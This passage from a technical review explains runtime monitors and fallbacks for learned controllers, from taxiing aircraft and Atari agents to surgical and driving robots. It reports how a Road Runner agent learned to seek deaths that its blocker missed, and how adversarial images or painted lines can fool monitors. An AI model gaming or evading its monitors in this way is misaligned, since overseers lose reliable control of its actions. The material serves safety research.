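The 0.019 threshold came from conformal calibration, which sets a threshold with a known error rate. Engineers run the finished monitor on failures that it did not see in training. To catch 99.5% of failures, they set the threshold so that 99.5% of the scores for these failures are above it, with a small correction for sample size. The guarantee requires new failures to come from the same source as the calibration failures. It holds regardless of how the monitor works or how good it is, but a poor monitor gets a threshold that causes many false alarms.

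Chakraborty and colleagues set the alarm threshold using 40,000 calibration pictures from the training conditions. The alarm sounds whenever the monitor's estimated probability of failure is 1.9% or more. Across all five runways and both kinds of sky, this threshold raised the average share of failures caught from 98.0% to 99.2%, but lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 89.8%. If a quarter of the pictures were failures, there were about 16 more false alarms for each additional failure caught.

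The monitor still caught less than 99.5% of failures in five of the ten test conditions, and only 98.1% in Newark under clear skies. The calibration set had no pictures from evenings or from either of the new runways, so the guarantee did not apply. When Chakraborty and colleagues added pictures from the test conditions to the calibration set, the average share of failures caught rose to 99.5%, but accuracy fell to 87.3%. An airline could do the same before using the system at a new airport if it had labelled failures from there.

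*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal methods to a similar taxiing task, using a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft and a set of 5,500 camera images.

### Slowing down or steering by GPS

In the 2023 study, the fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each picture that raised an alarm, and TaxiNet resumed normal control at the first picture that did not. At Grant County, one of the training runways, this shrank the unsafe set from 25.75% of starting states to 18.24%. With the 2024 monitor, the same fallback shrank it to 14.83%, which is 42% smaller than with TaxiNet alone.

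More than half of the unsafe set remained even though the monitor caught nearly all failure pictures on that runway, so the fallback was the main limit. In some states the aircraft starts so close to the edge, and points so far outwards, that it cannot turn in time. The fallback also brakes gently. At 25 pictures a second, an unbroken series of alarms slows the aircraft by only 0.25 metres per second each second, so stopping from 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds and 50 metres of runway. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because the 2023 calculation covers only 8 seconds. In that time the aircraft would slow only to 3 metres per second, so some states may count as safe merely because the aircraft has not yet reached the edge.

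*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the same bottleneck in 30 runs in which a monitored car failed its mission. The fallback took over in all 30 but was insufficient, while late or missing detection was a factor in only nine.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a fallback that keeps the aircraft moving. After an alarm, the same steering formula uses position and heading from GPS instead of TaxiNet's estimates. They simulated the GPS readings by adding random errors, typically 1 metre and 1 degree, to the true values. The unsafe set shrank considerably, though they give no percentage.

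| | Slowing down | Steering by GPS |
|---|---|---|
| What changes after an alarm | Speed | The source of the position and heading |
| Extra equipment | None | A sufficiently accurate receiver |
| Effect on a wrong steering command | Gives the aircraft more time, or stops it | Replaces the command |
| Cost of a false alarm | A small delay | Very little while GPS works |

Switching to GPS addresses the cause of the failure, because a strip of paint that misleads the camera does not affect GPS. But if accurate GPS were always available, the aircraft would hardly need TaxiNet. Falling back to GPS makes most sense where it is good enough for short periods but not for continuous use. Slowing down is less effective, but it works without a second source of position, and a false alarm on a single picture has almost no effect.

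The system made 25 decisions a second with the monitor and fallback running, compared with 33 for TaxiNet alone. An aircraft at taxiing speed therefore travels about 20 centimetres between decisions instead of 15. This difference matters little at that speed, but it would matter more for a faster vehicle.

Retraining on the failure pictures can also improve the primary network. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet this way, the unsafe set shrank by 20%, about half the reduction that the monitor and fallback achieved. TaxiNet's estimation error also fell by 10% on test runs in Atlanta. But the retrained network did worse than the original in some states, and it still failed where another runway joined from the right, a layout missing from the added pictures. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also focuses on the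 primary network. It trains controllers for taxiing and driving and calculates a lower bound on the probability that they stay safe.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

A fallback that starts only after the alarm may start too late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by restricting what the aircraft may do before any alarm. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the machine to plan the next few seconds, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from the new position.

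Their version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan follows the centreline using the camera. The fallback plan takes the aircraft to a recovery set, a group of states in which it can remain safe without the camera. For the taxiing aircraft, these are the states in which it is standing still on the runway, no more than 6 metres from the centreline. The computer chooses the best normal plan for which a fallback plan exists that meets three conditions:

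- The aircraft stays on the runway throughout, for every estimation error within a set tolerance.
- It ends in the recovery set, using only measurements that do not depend on the camera, such as speed.
- Both plans start with the same command.

If the alarm sounds at the next step, the aircraft has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan because of the shared command. It can continue with the rest of that plan without a new camera estimate.

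Suppose the aircraft brakes in a straight line and needs 12 metres to stop, and that its estimated position and heading may be off by up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. If the estimated heading is 10 degrees towards the edge, the true heading could be 17 degrees, and the aircraft could move 3.5 metres sideways while braking. To stop within the 6-metre limit, its estimated position must be no more than about 1.2 metres from the centreline. Further out, the computer would have to reduce the speed or the angle in advance, even with no sign of trouble. A larger tolerance for estimation errors makes normal taxiing more cautious, while a smaller one leads to more alarms.

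Sinha and colleagues also demonstrated the idea with a simulated drone that had to cross a road. If its camera failed, it was allowed to land on either side but not on the road. The drone first made sure it could still land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that could reach the far side. When a drone looked for a fallback only after its camera failed, it came down on the road. The experiment used a perfect monitor, so it tested only the planning.

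The method requires engineers to specify the recovery set in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) argues that hand-made fallbacks, and fixed sets of them, are inadequate for unfamiliar situations, and that systems should work out a suitable fallback on the spot. Stopping is a good fallback on an empty runway but a bad one if another aircraft is about to land. Sinha and colleagues' aircraft also cannot return to normal control after an alarm, so each false alarm ends the run.

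### A limit on missed faults

The planning guarantee holds only if the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first fault, which Sinha and colleagues define as an estimation error above 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They trained their perception network, which is not TaxiNet, on 40,000 pictures taken on clear mornings. They trained the monitor, an autoencoder, on the same pictures, so it had no examples of failures, and used its reconstruction error as an anomaly score.

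Sinha and colleagues used examples of failures only to set the threshold. They recorded 100 runs, about a third of them with rain, snow, darkness or a degraded picture, and noted the anomaly score at the first fault in each run that had one. Calibrating on one score per run keeps the samples independent, which successive pictures from the same run would not be because they are very similar.

Suppose 29 runs contained a fault, and the engineers are willing to miss 10% of faults. They set the threshold at the third-lowest of the 29 scores. If a new fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 30 positions below, between or above the recorded scores. The monitor misses the fault only if its score falls in one of the lowest three positions, which has a probability of 3 in 30, or 10%.

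In general, Sinha and colleagues prove that

P(miss) ≤ *δ* + 1 / (*n* + 1) + TV(*P*, *P*′)

Here *δ* is the miss rate that the engineers choose, and *n* is the number of faults in the calibration runs. The last term is the total variation distance between *P*, the distribution of calibration faults, and *P*′, the distribution of faults in use. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a safe plan exists at the start, the probability that the aircraft stays safe for a whole run is at least 1 minus the same three terms.

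In 900 test runs under the same mix of conditions, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting tested. The monitor raised almost no false alarms, even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that the fallback stopped would otherwise have done so. Most of the other stops were unnecessary, because faults were defined by the size of the estimation error. That definition worked better here than Gupta and colleagues' results would suggest, probably because once heavy rain or snow starts, it spoils every later picture and the steering has no chance to recover.

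A very low miss rate requires many recorded faults. The monitor can avoid sounding the alarm constantly only if *n* is greater than 1/*δ* − 1, so a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 1,000 faults. If a fault occurred in one run in 1,000 and the target was one undetected fault in a billion runs, the miss rate would have to be one in a million, and the engineers would need about a million faults. Simulators can supply that many, but the last term then depends on how closely the simulated faults resemble real ones.

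The distance term grows when new failures differ from the calibration data, and recording more of the old failures does not reduce it. With *n* = 29 and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 8.3% if conditions stay the same. A distance of 0.2 raises it to 28.3%, and for a completely new kind of fault the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Engineers cannot calculate the distance without examples of the new faults, and Sinha and colleagues say it cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions.

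An attacker can create new kinds of fault. *GUARDIAN* (2026) simulated an attack on the taxiing task by making small, calculated changes to the camera pictures, and found that an aircraft without a safety filter could break its safety limits. A detector whose threshold was calibrated on rain, snow and darkness is not guaranteed to detect failures caused by such pictures.

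## Reinforcement learners stopped by a network trained on dangerous actions

TaxiNet had finished training before anyone built a monitor for it, so researchers could map its failures in advance. They cannot do this while the primary network is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. It gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward, and it usually learns that an action is dangerous only by trying it. A monitor trained on examples of dangerous actions can stop the agent before it takes one, but the monitor has to assess an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

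### A blocker that imitates a person

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of monitor on three Atari video games. A person watched the agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The computer recorded each screen, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it.

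A second network, the blocker, learned from these records to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set its alarm threshold low to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. The person then stopped watching, and the blocker supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. As a fallback, a blocked action in Pong became "up", and in Space Invaders the agent made the same move without firing. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again.

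Atari games involve no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe. They chose only events that the agent could avoid by changing its action at the last moment.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the blocker | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 | About 4 hours |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 | About 4.5 hours, plus correcting labels |
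| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000, or 5 per 1,000 frames | 0.1 per 1,000 frames | About 4.5 hours, plus 20 minutes correcting labels |

Saunders and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, but false alarms seem to have done little harm, since agents with a blocker learned faster and scored higher than agents that received only the penalties.

The agents that received only penalties never stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalty, and its estimate of the danger faded. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The blocker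 therefore has to stay on as long as the agent keeps learning.

### Why Road Runner was harder

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and collects points. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets the agent replay part of the level, where it earns more than it would on Level 2, and reinforcement learners often learn to do this. The agent could therefore score more by finding deaths that the blocker would miss.

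With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not detect the danger, probably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

A monitor's miss rate can rise when the agent it monitors learns from reward. Suppose a monitor misses one kind of dangerous action in 100. An agent that chose dangerous actions at random would get past it 1% of the time. But if the missed action earns extra reward, the agent learns to repeat it, and soon the monitor misses almost all of the agent's dangerous actions. Training the monitor on separate data does not prevent this, because the agent still learns to take rewarded actions that the data doesn't cover.

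Much of the blocker's early failure came from bad labels. Saunders and colleagues found mistakes among the labels of the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker. Average deaths then fell from 2 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames. The remaining deaths show that the blocker still had gaps.

In Pong, by contrast, the blocker stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing them. The forbidden area was always in the same place and easy to recognise, so the agent had little to exploit.

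### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophic example. For Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Collecting examples takes more labour as the agent becomes safer. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, and *ρ* rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at this stage would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year.

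Deliberately seeking out danger is a faster way to collect examples of dangerous actions. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed on the left after the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, so it rarely came near the other two barriers. Waiting for examples at those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

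Another way to save labour is to call the person only when necessary. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that learns when to request help. After 5,000 steps, it performed about as well as an agent under continuous supervision. The expert in this experiment was another trained program, which can answer at any moment, unlike a person busy with other work.

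### Recovery RL

Recorded accidents can replace hours of human supervision. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a monitor on deliberate failures before the agent took its first action, much as NVIDIA proposed training SafetyNet on reckless driving. In the navigation tasks, for example, they repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle.

The system has three learned parts. The task policy is the primary network and learns only to earn reward. The safety critic is the monitor and estimates the risk of a constraint violation, such as hitting a wall. The recovery policy is the fallback and learns only to reduce that risk.

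The critic's estimate for taking action *a* in state *s* should satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *γ* · E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *c* is 1 if state *s* is a violation and 0 otherwise. The next state is *s*′, and *a*′ is the action that the whole system, including the fallback, takes there. E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later violations. After each step, the computer uses a batch of past experience to adjust the critic and reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

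This equation carries the estimate of danger back from each violation to the steps before it. If a violation is certain to occur *n* steps from now, the correct estimate is *γ*ⁿ. With *γ* = 0.85, that is 0.85 one step before the violation, 0.72 two steps before and 0.38 six steps before.

The switching rule is a threshold, *ε*:

- If *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *ε* for the action that the task policy proposes, the robot carries it out.
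- If *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *ε*, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.

In one simulated task, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The best version used *γ* = 0.85 and *ε* = 0.35, so an accurate critic would raise the alarm up to six steps before an accident that was certain to happen. It had trained on 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a violation.

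Suppose the task policy proposes lowering the gripper onto the red block, which is touching another. The critic's estimate is 0.52, so the computer discards the action. The recovery policy uses a learned model of the blocks to compare many sequences of movements, and carries out the first movement of the sequence with the lowest predicted risk. This nudges the red block away from its neighbour. At the next step, the task policy again proposes lowering the gripper. The estimate is now 0.2, so the robot goes ahead and grasps the block.

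The computer then records the nudge in two ways. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the movement the robot made. The task policy learns from a record that lists its own rejected proposal as the action that produced the result, so it learns what happens when it makes such a proposal. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed the task.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a related problem with hard switching. When the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the learner's policy, which can cut off the learner's training signal. However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a sufficiently permissive filter need not lower the agent's final performance. In its simulations, filtered agents did as well as unfiltered ones or better.

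### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods for safe learning and an agent that ignored safety. The tasks were four navigation problems and two versions of the block task, one with a moving obstacle. The researchers scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

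Four of the five earlier methods used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, but they mainly used its estimate to change what a single policy learned, whereas Recovery RL switched to a separate policy. This suggests that much of the gain came from the fallback rather than a better monitor. However, the ratio can hide a loss of performance. With the moving obstacle, Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the next best method.

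The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacle, using only pictures from an overhead camera. The test compared Recovery RL with two baselines, the unconstrained agent and one safe-learning method. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the better baseline, but each method had only three runs.

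Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The table gives the share of violations that happened while it was in control, for two types of recovery policy. The planning type uses a learned model to look ahead, while the direct type outputs an action immediately.

| Task | Direct recovery | Planning recovery |
|---|---|---|
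| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

In the ordinary block task, the critic raised an alarm before nearly every violation, but the alarm came too late or the recovery policy failed. On the surgical robot, which had to judge distances from small camera pictures, the critic raised no alarm before any of the violations, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. Thananjeyan and colleagues do not report how many alarms were false.

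### When the agent outgrows its monitor

A monitor becomes outdated as the agent learns. The agent may reach places that the training data did not cover, as in Road Runner. The correct risk estimate can also change in familiar places, because the critic predicts what will happen if the current agent continues. For example, a gripper near a stack of blocks is in more danger under a clumsy agent than under a skilled one.

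The obvious remedy is to retrain the monitor alongside the agent. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person return for further periods of oversight, and Recovery RL updates its critic after every step. In the block task, turning off these updates reduced performance only slightly, while skipping the critic's training before the first action reduced it greatly. The task was small, and the recorded accidents may already have covered most of what the agent could do. A monitor for a larger environment would probably depend more on the updates.

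Retraining also may fail to correct the critic's false alarms, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have led to. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the critic trains only on the actions of a cautious safety policy. The training data then includes few of the actions the critic will have to evaluate, such as dragging a bag along a table.

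A monitor that works well prevents accidents, so it has fewer to learn from and could forget the earlier ones, as the Pong agent forgot its penalties. The critic in *FAITH* (2026) therefore trains on stored experience that includes early dangerous and near-dangerous steps. The system also gives the backup policy control from time to time, so that the critic also learns from the results of that policy's actions.

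### Monitors built for a changing agent

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, kept the monitor and the recovery policy fixed while the agent learned. Their monitor is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Before the robot moves, the system uses this model to simulate the next few steps under the agent's current policy and adds up the predicted violations, so the forecast changes as the agent learns. The agent starts with a policy learned from demonstrations of the task instead of random behaviour. In simulation, Li and colleagues collected examples of failure by adding noise to this starting policy, so the examples resembled the mistakes it was likely to make.

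In four simulated tasks, this monitor reduced failed episodes by 12% to 48% compared with a Recovery RL-style critic. The reduction was largest in a task with a rolling ball and smallest in one with a fragile vase, where it was well within the variation between runs. On a real robot arm, the system reduced failures across three tasks by 73.1% compared with learning without a monitor. The simulated agents still failed in about 900 to 3,400 episodes per million steps, so the method is better suited to tasks where failure means spilled water or a knocked-over object than to tasks where failure must never happen.

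A fixed monitor can also raise an alarm when its own estimate is unreliable. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), the critic outputs both a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence. In one test, the critic's uncertainty about a difficult spot fell, as intended, as the number of training runs there rose from 20 to 200.

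Shithil and Liu tested the critic on runs that resembled its training data and on runs with changes such as new camera angles, unfamiliar objects or rearranged cables. "Caught" is the share of unsafe runs that raised an alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of safe runs that raised one.

| Task | Caught, familiar | False alarms, familiar | Caught, altered | False alarms, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
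| Pulling out a block (simulated) | 92% | 6% | 73% | 12% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 66% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 82% | 14% | 57% | 9% |

The critic missed more unsafe runs in every altered task, although the measure of evidence was meant for such cases. It missed 43% of the unsafe runs with the USB plug.

The complete system still made learning safer. During three hours of practice with the USB plug, the robot averaged 56 unsafe events without a monitor, 35 with a Recovery RL-style critic and 15 with the new critic. The final success rate was 83% with the new critic and 68% with the older type. Shithil and Liu attribute the gain to the measure of evidence, because the robot had 32 unsafe events when the new critic used risk alone. But the measure alone cannot explain why false alarms on the altered USB runs fell from 36% to 9%, because adding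 a second reason to raise an alarm cannot reduce false alarms. The two versions must also have differed in something else, such as their thresholds.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train the switching rule. A scheduler chooses between the learning agent and two automatic helpers, one that follows a successful demonstration and one that carries out a programmed plan. To keep the scheduler from relying on the helpers for too long, the system regularly makes the agent work alone for a while and measures its progress. In a ring-moving task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

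Across five tasks on a real robot arm, a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 14.29% for the best earlier method. This greatly reduces the human labour that limited Saunders and colleagues, but the total intervention rate, including automatic helpers, was still 56%. The scheduler learns from task rewards and a penalty for assistance, rather than from a separate estimate of danger. Lin and colleagues kept a person ready to override the robot, mostly early in training, when the agent was most likely to act unsafely.

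## Cars and robots monitored by networks that recognise unfamiliar scenes

Some monitors learn only from ordinary operation and raise an alarm when a scene does not resemble the scenes they were trained on. They need no recorded accidents, unlike monitors that learn from accidents, which also tend to do worse when the task changes.

### Rebuilding a picture to test whether it is familiar

The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that turns a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network relies on what the training pictures have in common. If they all show roads, a few numbers for the road's position, width and curve may be enough to rebuild most of the picture. A flooded field does not follow the same pattern, so the decoder rebuilds it badly.

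Bui and Marks (2020), in *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, explain why a classifier needs this kind of check. A network that sorts pictures into kittens and puppies will call a kumquat one or the other. Adding a third category for everything else would require examples of every other kind of picture.

Bui and Marks trained an autoencoder on 50,000 handwritten digits, then gave it new digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the error between each picture and the autoencoder's reconstruction as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The pictures were 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, so this error can range from 0 to 28. It averaged 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for clothes, so a typical pixel was off by about 9% of the brightness range for digits and 28% for clothes.

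Digits and clothes are easy to tell apart. Bui and Marks point out that an unfamiliar picture can also happen to be close to the training pictures, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that a picture is familiar.

### A robot that slows down in unfamiliar places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to decide when a camera-guided robot could rely on its neural network. The robot followed the network in familiar kinds of places, driving 50% faster than a safe baseline policy, and went back to the safe behaviour in unfamiliar ones. According to *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019), the robot was a model race car in a hallway, and the autoencoder learned from the same pictures as the collision-avoidance network.

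False alarms only slow this robot down. Suppose it drives at 2 metres per second when cautious and 3 when it follows the network. A 60-metre hallway then takes 30 seconds at the cautious speed and 20 at the faster one. If false alarms slow the robot over a tenth of the distance, the trip takes 21 seconds. Frequent false alarms are tolerable with a fallback this mild, but they would not be if the fallback were an emergency stop on a motorway.

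While it drives cautiously, the robot can collect pictures of the new place for further training, so that it can drive faster there later. However, the autoencoder that monitors the primary network may learn the place first and stop raising alarms before the primary network is ready. The autoencoder only has to learn what the place looks like, while the primary network has to learn how to avoid hitting anything in it.

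*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency* argues that the method would probably not work on real roads. A hallway is so regular that an autoencoder can almost memorise it, whereas street pictures contain many details that should not affect the steering, such as cloud shapes and shop sign colours.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle and measured how many crashes its autoencoder could predict. They tested it in a simulator on three publicly available driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. The networks learned to steer by imitating a person who drove ten laps on each of three tracks, and were trained on 41,546 pictures from the central camera. The autoencoder was trained on pictures from the same laps, including those from two side cameras.

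The threshold also comes from ordinary driving. Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for quantities that are always positive, to the rebuilding errors on the training pictures. The curve's average is its shape parameter *α* divided by its rate parameter *β*. In their example, *α* = 15 and *β* = 392, so the average error is about 0.038. Engineers choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the error that only this share of ordinary pictures should exceed. In the example, the threshold is about 0.056 for a rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%. SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few pictures before comparing them with the threshold, so a single odd picture does not set off the alarm.

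Stocco and Calzana then ran 72 simulations at up to 30 miles per hour, most of them with rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle that the networks had never trained on. They counted crashes and departures from the road instead of wrong steering angles, because nobody knows the correct angle for a new scene. They divided the recorded drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if it sounded in a window that ended more than four seconds before the crash or departure.

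| | Target false alarm rate 5% | Target false alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and departures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarms in altered conditions | 1,027 (11.9% of safe windows) | 619 (5.2% of safe windows) |
| False alarm rate in training conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Alarm precision in altered conditions | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in ordinary conditions alongside the 77%, but its detailed results give 4.6% at the same threshold. With three-second windows, a 4.6% rate means about one false alarm a minute in good weather. The stricter threshold reduces that to about one every 25 minutes, but the monitor misses 44% of the crashes and departures.

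A four-second warning is useful because a car at 30 miles per hour covers more than 50 metres in that time, while hard braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in about 15 metres. The predictions were nearly as good six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana caution that the weather in their simulations changed gradually, so signs of trouble were visible long before most crashes. There would be no such early signs if a child ran into the road. They also ran the monitor on recorded pictures, without a fallback, so the experiment does not show how many crashes the alarms would have prevented.

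The results for the three driving networks confirm that a monitor's alarms are less often correct when the network it monitors is better. Chauffeur crashed or left the road least often, with danger ahead in about 3% of its windows, compared with about 8% for the other two. SelfOracle caught 81% of Chauffeur's failures, compared with 76% for each of the others, and its false alarm rate was lower for Chauffeur. Even so, only 20% of its alarms for Chauffeur were correct, compared with about 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch.

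In ordinary traffic, the share of correct alarms would be much lower still. If one window in 1,000 preceded a crash and SelfOracle kept its 77% detection rate and 4.6% false alarm rate, that share would be about 1.6%. Switching to a fallback would then reduce total harm only if it caused harm on fewer than 1.6% of alarms.

The 77% figure is for the best of several autoencoders. A much simpler one, with a single hidden layer, detected 72%. Another monitor, which predicted each picture from the ones before it, was slightly better overall at ranking dangerous windows above safe ones, but it detected only 10% of the failures at the same target rate. Its threshold, set using ordinary driving, was too high for most dangerous scenes. A monitor can therefore produce useful scores and still miss most failures because engineers had no examples of failure to set its threshold with.

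### The same pictures but a different task

In both of these designs, the monitor and the primary network trained on the same scenes. Engineers usually hope to make the two independent by training them on different data, but a familiarity monitor has to share some of the primary's data because it must recognise scenes unlike those the primary trained on. If SelfOracle had trained on snowy roads, it would have reconstructed snow well and raised no alarm when a driving network trained only in sunshine first encountered snow.

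The autoencoder is independent of the driving network because the two learn different tasks. A driving network can learn a false association between a picture and a steering angle, such as turning left whenever there is a certain tree. The autoencoder never learns steering angles, so it cannot learn that association, but it cannot detect it either. If the tree appears in the training pictures, the autoencoder rebuilds it accurately and raises no alarm while the car turns the wrong way.

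*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) criticises SelfOracle mainly because the monitor has no information about what happens inside the driving network and is connected to it only through their shared training set. Other monitors, such as ThirdEye, use information from inside the driving network, which gives them a better chance of detecting a problem in a familiar scene but ties them more closely to the network they are supposed to check.

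### Why unfamiliar scenes and wrong decisions differ

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) uses a simulated robot car to show that only some unfamiliar things matter. The car should ignore a new corridor colour but not a traffic cone, even if neither appeared in the training data. The monitor therefore estimated how uncertain the system was about a collision. This uncertainty was low in familiar scenes and high when cones were in view.

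A network can also make a wrong decision in a familiar scene. Ferreira and colleagues describe an attack in which someone paints black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane. The road still looks much like any other, and the researchers warn that such attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

An autoencoder can also miss small but important objects, because the rebuilding error is an average over the whole picture. Stocco and Calzana's driving networks used pictures of 13,200 pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a distant child takes up 50 pixels of such a picture. Even if the autoencoder gets all 50 as wrong as possible, the average error rises by less than 0.004. In the example with the gamma distribution, the average error on ordinary pictures is 0.018 below the 5% threshold, so an otherwise ordinary picture with the child in it would not raise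 an alarm. SelfOracle's tests used rain and fog, which autoencoders detect best because they change nearly every pixel.

In altered conditions, SelfOracle at the 5% threshold raised 1,027 alarms in scenes that the cars drove through safely, about 72% of all its alarms. It also raised no alarm before 121 crashes or departures, 23% of the failures.

### A fast detector and a slower judge

A second model could decide whether an unfamiliar scene is dangerous. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage monitor. Both stages are based on language models trained on a far broader range of material than any robot's own data. Three of the researchers had also devised the fallback plans for the taxiing aircraft.

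The monitor was meant to catch dangers that are not errors of perception or control. An air taxi may locate its landing pad accurately and be able to touch down precisely, but it still should not land if the building is on fire. A monitor that checks only the accuracy of the position estimate would miss the fire.

The fast stage tests whether the robot has been in a similar situation before. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and an embedding model turns this description into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The robot keeps the vectors of its previous ordinary observations. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new vector *e* is

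score(*e*) = −max [*e* · *e*ᵢ / (‖*e*‖ ‖*e*ᵢ‖)]

Here the *e*ᵢ are the stored vectors. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, so a score near −1 means the robot has a very similar observation on record. In their tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five closest matches instead of only the closest. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for ordinary observations, each compared with all the others, so about one ordinary observation in 20 raises an alarm. This is a standard method, for which they cite Richter and Roy.

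If the fast stage raises an alarm, the slow stage sends the description and a list of fallbacks to a larger language model. The model either lets the robot continue or chooses a fallback.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the fast stage on written scenarios for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and an air taxi. When the stored observations were varied enough, it identified unusual scenes more accurately than GPT-4, a much larger language model, did when asked directly. MPNet, one of the embedding models that did well, has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The fast stage combined broad training with a record of what was ordinary for the robot, which GPT-4 lacked. In the air taxi scenarios, for instance, a flying bird was ordinary but a swarming flock was not, a distinction that general knowledge alone would not settle.

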